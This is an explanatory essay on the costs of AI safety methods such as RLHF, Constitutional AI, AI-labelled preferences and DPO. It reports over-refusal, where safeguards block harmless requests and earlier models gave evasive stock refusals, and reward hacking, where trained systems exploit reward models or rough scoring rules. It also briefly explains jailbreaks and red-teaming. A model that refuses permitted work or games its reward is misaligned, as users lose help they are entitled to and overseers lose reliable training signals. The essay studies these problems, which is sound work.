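# Can research make expensive AI safety methods cheap enough to require?

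## What does it cost to make an AI system safe, and how is the cost measured?

The alignment tax, also called the "safety tax", is the extra cost of a safe AI system over an otherwise similar system without the safety work. Much of this cost is not money. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, count developers' time, additional computing power and lost performance as well as expense.

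"Alignment" is narrower than "safety". Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that an AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what people want. Such a system may still help a user build a weapon, so developers also add safeguards against misuse by their customers. The tax includes the cost of those safeguards too.

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists a 2017 article by the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Wiktionary's earliest example of the phrase is from a talk Christiano gave in 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Some references date the talk to 2020, when the text came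 out. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea, described a tension between having an AI system that robustly tries to do what its operator wants and having one that is competent. He called the gap between them the tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

With no alignment tax, the safe system works as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the other extreme, which LessWrong's contributors call "Max Tax", making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. The contributors expect real cases to fall in between. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay on the same forum, raises the possibility that safety work could improve a system on balance.

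The commercially realistic range is much narrower, because no firm would keep paying until its product was worthless. Jan Leike, one of the two leads of OpenAI's alignment team in 2022, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from no later than January 2023, that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers can easily switch suppliers, so a company whose model costs 10 percent more than its competitors' could lose many of them in the long run. Timing makes firms even more reluctant. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, another LessWrong essay, points out that a company that has released an embarrassing product probably wishes it had paid for more precautions. Before the launch, though, the company is thinking about a faster rival and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

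### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguished two ways of getting safe systems built despite the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which might mean persuading a single company to accept a slower or more expensive product, or arranging an agreement under which all of them accept one. The other is to reduce the tax through research until it is small enough that developers will choose the safe version anyway. Researchers can start from a kind of system that is easy to align but performs poorly (perhaps one whose reasoning people can readily follow) and make it competitive, or they can start from the systems that companies already build and find ways to align those.

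Policy mostly helps with paying the tax rather than reducing it. Rohin Shah commented in the Alignment Newsletter on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post in which Christiano shared the slides of the talk, and described one branch of strategy and policy work as improving the ability to pay technical taxes. But the two approaches depend on each other. Reducing the tax leaves less for persuasion or law to accomplish, and a legislature considering whether to require a safety method will want to know what it costs.

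Leike writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces standards on all of them. A rule that binds every firm removes the disadvantage of adopting an expensive safety method first, but the method remains expensive. Leike lists reasons why even a company without competitors would resist the expense: customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs put off investors, and each day of delay loses revenue.

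### How developers train, guard and test a language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, pretrained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, but that is a different skill from answering a question well or declining to answer a dangerous one.

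Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of material, which the developer selects for the behaviour it wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

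Fine-tuning changes the main model itself, whereas a safety classifier is an additional model, often a much smaller one. It reads a user's request or the main model's answer and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it or hands the request to a weaker model. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent requests. Better classifiers reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Askell and colleagues, who used an open-source classifier to score their models' output for toxic language, warned that agreement among human annotators about which texts are toxic can be poor.

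Red-teaming measures how well a safeguard withstands people trying to defeat it. The developer pays or invites people to attack, then records how many attempts succeeded, how long the first success took and how much harmful detail the attackers obtained. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful questions in a field, such as the making of biological weapons. It worries developers more than a prompt that happens to work once, because an attacker who has found it can reuse it. If fifty people fail to break a safeguard in a thousand hours, the developer has learned only that it withstands those fifty people for that long. Stronger assurance takes more hours from more skilled attackers, which adds to the cost of making the system safe.

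### Leike's three taxes

Leike's post divides the tax according to what the developer loses: performance, development effort or time.

A performance tax is a drop in capability, as when an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores a lower Z′. Leike proposes measuring the drop by how much more computation the aligned model needs, when it answers, to raise its score from Z′ back to Z. If the developer must generate two answers every time and keep the better one, computation doubles and the tax is 100 percent. If the model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, it generates three extra answers on those tasks, and the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's figure is 40 percent, which counts the first answer as an extra.) Refusals can be a performance tax too. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate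 uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and found more users, though Leike adds that the products differed in other respects and that this is only a correlation.

Development taxes are the effort and expense of the safety work, including researchers' time, computing, software, and hiring and paying people to label data. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that does not depend on the model's size, since aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of work. Leike still suspects that the tax is more likely to rise than fall as a share of development cost as models get larger, because a more expensive model justifies a bigger alignment team.

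The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. Leike cautions that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, particularly once they do work that people struggle to evaluate, and that speeding up the existing process will not help with those.

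A method can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, so any single figure for "the cost of safety" hides such differences. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides the competitiveness of proposals for safe AI into performance, cost and date. It rates value learning (taking the most advanced systems and training them to have human values) as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but poor on date, because getting it right would probably take longer than the alternatives.

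### The units

When people do the work, its cost is naturally measured in hours and in price per label, where a label is one human judgement, such as which of two answers is better. The price affects quality as well as the budget. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, even though their labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. With cheaper labels, they could have asked several people about each comparison and seen where they disagreed.

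Training compute is the amount of calculation in a training run. One common unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. InstructGPT's fine-tuning took 4.9 for the imitation step and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining compute. Leike's figure of 5 to 20 percent is higher, presumably because it includes salaries, labelling and infrastructure, which suggests that computing was not the main expense.

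Compute overhead is the computation a safety method adds when the model runs, expressed as a percentage of what the unprotected model uses. Checking each request with a classifier adds overhead, as does generating several answers and keeping the best. This overhead recurs with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once per model.

Capability cost is the drop in a model's performance on ordinary tasks, usually measured in points on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Ouyang and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax". Benchmarks leave out much of what users care about, and Leike notes that they measure a model's general usability poorly.

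False refusals are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or sends to a weaker model. Even a low rate of false refusals can matter, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which a hundred are dangerous, and its classifier catches all hundred but also blocks one in a thousand harmless requests. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests a day, which make up 99 percent of everything it blocks.

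A safeguard's cost can look quite different in dollars than as a percentage of the cost of the system it protects. Suppose a company's chatbot uses $1,000 of computing to answer a million questions, and a safety classifier adds $200, an overhead of 20 percent. Two years later, better chips and software have cut the price of all computing by 90 percent, so the chatbot costs $100 per million questions and the classifier $20. The overhead is still 20 percent, and a rival that leaves out the classifier has the same proportional advantage as before. If safety researchers then design a classifier that needs a quarter of the computation, its cost falls to $5 and the overhead to 5 percent, which shrinks the rival's advantage. If the company meanwhile has ten times as many customers, its total bill for protection is $50, compared with $200 under the old classifier.

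Neither figure is right for every purpose. A firm competing on price will look at the overhead, while a regulator asking whether a small company can afford a safeguard may care more about the dollars. The importance of a percentage also depends on the size of the cost it is added to. Leike imagines AI systems that do alignment research at a cost of 1 percent of the budget for developing the next model. A tax of 1,000 percent would make a commercial product unviable, but it would raise the cost of this research to only 11 percent of the budget, which a developer might well accept.

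These calculations matter because an expensive safety method can remain both unused and expensive. Companies do not adopt it voluntarily, since rivals would undercut them, and lawmakers hesitate to require it, since in many fields they weigh the cost of a precaution first. As long as nobody has to use the method, few people have a commercial reason to make it cheaper. Christiano's second approach offers a way out if someone pays for the research before there is a market or a mandate. It is an empirical question whether such research can make a method cheap enough to require without losing the protection it provides. Prices may fall because all computing gets cheaper, with little help from safety research, or companies may find the savings only once a rule compels them to look. A method may also become cheap because it has been changed in ways that stop it from protecting anyone.

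## How did training on human feedback become affordable?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, called the reward. Video games come with a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. If the rule captures the goal only roughly, the robot will often satisfy the rule without achieving the goal.

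A person can watch a robot and judge how well it is doing. But such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind called it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward. They wanted to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. In their Atari experiments, each agent trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps per second of game time, or about 930 hours of play. Someone rating all of it at normal speed would need 23 working weeks to train one agent on one game.

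### A model in place of the rater

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements about the rest. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. The software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent continues training with the updated version.

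The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent answers that way than when they had to assign scores. But a comparison only shows which clip is better, and the agent needs a number to maximise. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the software adds these up. If clip A totals *a* and clip B totals *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

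P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) means 2.718 raised to the power *a*. Suppose a simulated robot strides forward in clip A, which totals 2, and wobbles on the spot in clip B, which totals 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals matters: 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

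Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the totals barely change. If the person picks B, which the model gave only a 27 percent chance, the penalty is 1.31 and training makes a larger change, lowering A's total and raising B's. Because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, the researchers also assumed that one response in ten was random, which lowers the model's probability for A from 73 percent to 71.

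The researchers also tried to save labour by choosing the questions carefully. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. All three models predicted the winner of each pair, and the person saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The researchers reasoned that they would learn little from a person's answer when the models already agreed. On some tasks, however, the agent did better when the software picked pairs at random. The researchers described their selection rule as a crude approximation, and most of the saving in labour seems to have come from the reward model itself.

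That saving was large. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For the Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons, whose clips total about five hours of footage, just over half a percent of the agent's 930 hours of play. Results on the games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated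 robot to do backflips, for which they had no scoring rule.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. The cost of labelling had fallen to roughly that of computing, so eliminating it would have cut the total by only about 60 percent.

However, people had to keep comparing examples of the agent's behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent moved on to behaviour that was missing from the reward model's training data. This kind of mismatch between training data and later data is called distribution shift. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

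### From clips to text

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and showed labelers four possible outputs at once so that they had to read the prompt only once. Training was cheap for simple matters of style. With 5,000 such judgements, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. Quadrupling the number of judgements made no clear difference.

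Training the model to summarise took 60,000 labels. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of posts from the web forum Reddit and 84 percent of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers simply checked for copying because it let them work quickly. The researchers picked the same summary as the labelers only 46 percent of the time, though they agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 25 percent. Because labelling continued during training, the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeler's answers by the time the team noticed the problem.

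The next project spent more on labelers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. They paid labelers by the hour instead of by the comparison, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, compared with a few seconds for the clips of 2017. Reinforcement learning on their largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days).

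With this extra care, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the feedback wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percent, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. A developer could therefore replace some labour with computing, which was getting cheaper.

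A reward model saves labour only as long as its predictions hold, and an agent that trains against it for long enough will find outputs that it scores too highly. Both language projects guarded against this by subtracting a penalty:

adjusted reward = *r* − β log(*p*/*q*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, *p* is the probability that the model in training produces that answer, and *q* is that probability before reinforcement learning began. With β at 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 points. To see how much the penalty mattered, they trained models with weaker and weaker penalties, which allowed more optimisation, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people judged them to be worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually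 the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

### What InstructGPT cost

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 prompts for which contractors had ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 rankings yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt at once solved this and saved computing, because the reward model processed each answer only once. The researchers also used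 a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train the main model, which had 175 billion.

The two stages of fine-tuning together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.8 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures leave out the work of the contractors and of the researchers who screened them, instructed them and answered their questions.

The percentage is also low because GPT-3 was expensive to train. Human labour per project rose between 2017 and 2020, from a few hours to thousands. But once a reward model has been trained on human judgments, it can score any number of answers, and a bigger language model does not need proportionally more labels. So as pretraining budgets grew, the cost of feedback became small by comparison.

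Most of this money went toward making the model more helpful. When a user's request conflicted with avoiding harm, the labelers who produced the training data put the request first, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that in most cases InstructGPT would follow an instruction even if the result could be harmful. Only 0.4 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit safety constraint. Labelers did consider truthfulness and toxic language, but the 1.8 percent is better read as the computing needed to get GPT-3 to follow instructions than as the computing needed to make it safe.

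### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call all training after pretraining "post-training", and human feedback is only one part of it. For years the split of computing between pretraining and post-training stayed close to InstructGPT's. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer without anyone expressing a preference.

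The new stage started small. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that spending on it "is small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts post-training at about 5 percent of the total compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 took 2.8 million GPU-hours of pretraining, then 147,000 of reinforcement learning. The stage has grown rapidly since then. In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though it expected that pace to last little more than a year.

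At least one company has since used more computing for reinforcement learning than went into pretraining the underlying model. Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed this about its model Composer 1.5, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Programming suits this kind of training unusually well, so general-purpose models may have a different split.

No developer appears to have published how much of its post-training serves safety. But post-training has grown mainly through training for capability, and preference tuning, the stage that descends from Christiano's method, can use a tiny fraction of the compute. Lambert reproduces the compute figures for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Each preference-tuning job ran on 64 GPUs for at most about 18 hours, or 1,152 GPU-hours. A later extension of the reinforcement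 learning on checkable tasks ran on 224 GPUs for 21 days, or almost 113,000 GPU-hours, about a hundred times as much. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, so only part of its compute goes to safety. The total used for safety could still exceed the preference-tuning figure, because a developer can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in other stages.

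These shares describe finished training runs, which make up a minority of what developers spend on computing for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts them at 9.6 percent of that spending for OpenAI, and at 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. In post-training, too, Lambert estimates that working out a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs, because a team must try many combinations of data and settings to find one that works. A developer that starts from a published recipe can skip much of that search.

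## What did AI feedback and direct preference methods save?

Even with a reward model, InstructGPT needed contractors to rank answers to tens of thousands of prompts, and the reinforcement learning was complicated to run. Researchers later addressed these problems separately, by having models produce the preference labels and by simplifying the training algorithm.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic first used AI feedback to judge harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels identifying them. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a model apply it.

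The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful, even to people with bad intentions. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. Software then prompts the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to remove the harmful content, it rewrites the answer to advise against hacking. The model critiques and revises its answer to each prompt four times. Each round uses one of 16 principles, picked at random. Bai and colleagues ran this on 182,831 prompts, of which 42,496 were written by people trying to provoke the model and the rest by another model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about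 as well when they revised their answers without a critique.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a model replaces the human labeler. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label, for example 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. This worked much better than simply labeling A as the better answer, because the percentages were a fairly good guide to how often the model was right. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

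Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. It was also far less evasive. Anthropic's earlier models often gave stock refusals because the crowdworkers who labelled their training data had rewarded evasion. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer a refusal with an explanation, while those who labelled the older models' data were not.

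The model wrote 57 percent of the labels in the final mixture. People still supplied the rest, 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to evaluate the results. But a written constitution also saves time when the developer wants to change the model's behaviour. With too much training, the model became preachy and told hostile users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help and required no new human labelling.

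### Labels from people and from models

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested whether human and AI labels work equally well when everything else stays the same, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is Anthropic's name for the general approach. The researchers took existing human comparisons of answers for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. A large model, PaLM 2 L, labelled the same pairs. The researchers then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a much smaller language model, and asked people to judge the results.

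The labelling model's choice depended partly on the order of the two summaries. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest model in the family did so in 56 percent. They therefore asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people split about evenly when they compared the two trained models directly. Part of the improvement over the starting model came from longer answers. Correcting for length lowered the rates for summaries to 59 and 61 percent.

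In harmless dialogue, the task closest to safety, people rated 88 percent of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76 percent after training on human labels and 64 percent before either. These results favor AI feedback, but the raters did not score whether the answers were useful. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would also be harmless.

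The AI labels reflected human preferences less accurately. Reward models trained on them correctly predicted held-out human preferences 74.2 percent of the time for summaries and 67.8 percent for helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3 and 76.0 percent for those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well it will train another model. So a developer cannot tell whether cheap labels are good enough just by checking how often they match human ones.

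### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with an AI. The human price is based on an average of 304 words per label at Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The AI price covers two GPT-4 calls, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. The estimate leaves out training annotators, paying experts more and setting up the AI labelling.

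*HRLAIF* (2024) reports a much larger cost gap. Comparing nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with people, three of whom labelled each pair. The model's labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A multi-stage procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75 percent and added ¥0.03 to the cost per prompt.

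By 2026, Lambert estimated that a human preference label cost about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label less than $0.01. Human labels therefore cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels, up from about 11 times in Lee and colleagues' estimate, although the tasks differ. Human labour costs about the same as before, while models have become cheaper and better at judging. At these prices, the 182,831 harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* would cost at least $183,000 from people and less than $1,830 from a model.

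A price per label also leaves out the delays and wasted data involved in buying from people. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in the same textbook, describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer must book work in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead. The buyer often discards much of the early data because its quality is poor, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The model may also change during the contract, which makes comparisons of its old answers less useful. A team without a working training pipeline can easily waste most of the money.

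### Noise and bias

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the opposite. A developer can reduce noise, but not bias, by buying more labels. If three people each pick the better answer 75 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. But a model that favours long answers will repeat that bias across its labels, so training on more of them teaches the bias more thoroughly.

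Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve this. Lee and colleagues had their labelling model reason through each pair of answers 16 times, with some randomness, and averaged the results. Agreement with people fell from 78 percent to between 73 and 76 percent, depending on the amount of randomness. Swapping the order of the answers did help, but it corrects a bias the researchers already knew about. Models also tend to rate their own writing above other models' writing, which is harder to correct when a developer uses one model both to write answers and to judge them.

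One compromise is to pay people only for the difficult comparisons. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert cites in *Lecture 7*, describes a method that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to a model. According to Lambert, later research found this kind of mixture best on broad evaluations that include reasoning. Suppose a developer sends 10 percent of its comparisons to people at $1 each and the rest to a model at one cent each. The average cost falls to about 11 cents, a saving of 89 percent. People still account for more than nine-tenths of that cost, so any further saving depends on sending them fewer comparisons. The risk is that the model will misjudge some comparisons that look easy, and no person will see them to catch the mistake.

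### Why PPO needs four models

Cheaper labels do not reduce the cost of reinforcement learning itself. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which runs four models. The language model in training writes the answers, and the reward model scores them. A frozen copy of the starting model provides the probability *q* for the penalty on drifting too far from it. The value model, often another copy of the language model, predicts the final score before the answer is complete.

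PPO needs that prediction because the same score may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. If an answer scores 0.73 and the value model predicted 0.45, PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely because it scored 0.28 above the prediction. This difference is called the advantage. If the value model predicted 0.90, PPO makes the tokens less likely. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set amount, such as 20 percent, the algorithm stops pushing it further until the next batch of answers.

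The language model and the value model both learn during the run, so they need extra memory for the training calculations. The language model must also keep writing new answers, which needs different software optimisations from training. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that NVIDIA spread PPO across 12 machines with eight GPUs each, for models of only 8 billion parameters. The language model took eight machines, the value model two, and the other models one each.

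### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2023, after using a little algebra to find that the separate reward model was unnecessary. Lambert gives the full derivation.

RLHF looks for the probabilities *p* that give the highest average of

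*r* − β log(*p*/*q*)

where *r* is the reward for an answer and *q* is the answer's probability under the starting model. For a single prompt, define a new set of probabilities

*p*\* = *q* exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *q* exp(*r*/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

*r* = β log(*p*\*/*q*) + β log *Z*

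Substituting this for *r* turns the quantity that RLHF maximises into the average of β log *Z* − β log(*p*/*p*\*). Training cannot change *Z*, and the average of log(*p*/*p*\*) is zero when *p* equals *p*\* and positive otherwise, so *p*\* is the best possible solution. It takes the original model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward answers and lowers the others.

Nobody can calculate *Z*, because there are far too many possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns rewards into the chance that a person prefers one answer, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and have the same *Z*, so it cancels. If a person preferred answer A to answer B, DPO minimises

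loss = −log σ(β log(*p*A/*q*A) − β log(*p*B/*q*B))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Everything in this expression is a probability that the software can read directly from the language model or its frozen copy.

Training can change the predicted preference with only small changes to each token's probability. For example, when β is 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms must reach 10 to raise the predicted chance that a person prefers A from 50 to 73 percent. If each answer has 100 tokens, it is enough to make every token of A about 5 percent more likely and every token of B about 5 percent less likely.

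DPO therefore needs no reward model or value model, and the model being trained doesn't have to write new answers during training. DPO still needs the frozen copy, but the developer can run it over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results. This halves peak memory use compared with running the frozen copy and the trained model together.

### How much computing the simpler methods save

Hu and colleagues tested three relatives of DPO that also learn from a fixed collection of answers. These used about 9 percent of PPO's computing and ran on four machines instead of 12. Unlike DPO, they all use a reward model to score the answers beforehand, so a developer must still train one. GPT-4 gave the best of the three an average score of 7.06, about the same as PPO's 7.02. The other two scored 6.05 and 5.62, below the starting model's 6.45. Human reviewers also rated the best method about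 equal to PPO, but they judged only content, clarity and friendliness, not whether the answers were true.

DPO's saving can also shrink in practice. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that because preference labels are expensive, many developers still train a reward model and use it to rank extra answers for methods like DPO. Mao and colleagues did this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They drew the answers from the starting model because they lacked the computing power to keep generating new ones from the model in training. Their training data therefore did not include any new mistakes the model learned during training.

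### Why PPO still beats DPO

Lambert cites several comparisons in which DPO was "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. Some gave both methods the same data, and one examined the effect of fresh answers from the model being trained.

Fresh answers are one likely reason. Another is that DPO's loss rewards only a wider gap between the two answers, and training can widen it by making both less likely. Suppose the preferred answer, A, and the rejected answer, B, each start with a probability of 10 percent, and training lowers A to 8 percent and B to 1 percent. The loss improves, but 11 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared. If B was dangerous, the model is now less likely to repeat it, but the loss doesn't guarantee what the model will write instead. Some newer versions of DPO generate and label answers during training, which addresses the problem but reduces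 the saving.

For many developers, the small loss of quality is worth accepting. DPO is easy to run, so a team can try more datasets in the same time, and Lambert argues that the data usually matters much more than the algorithm.

### GRPO and the value model

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps reinforcement learning but drops the value model. DeepSeek introduced it in a paper on mathematical reasoning and later used it to train R1. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software compares each score with the group's average:

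advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The group average replaces the value model's prediction, so the developer no longer has to train that model or hold it in memory. GRPO also needs no reward model on tasks where software can check the answer.

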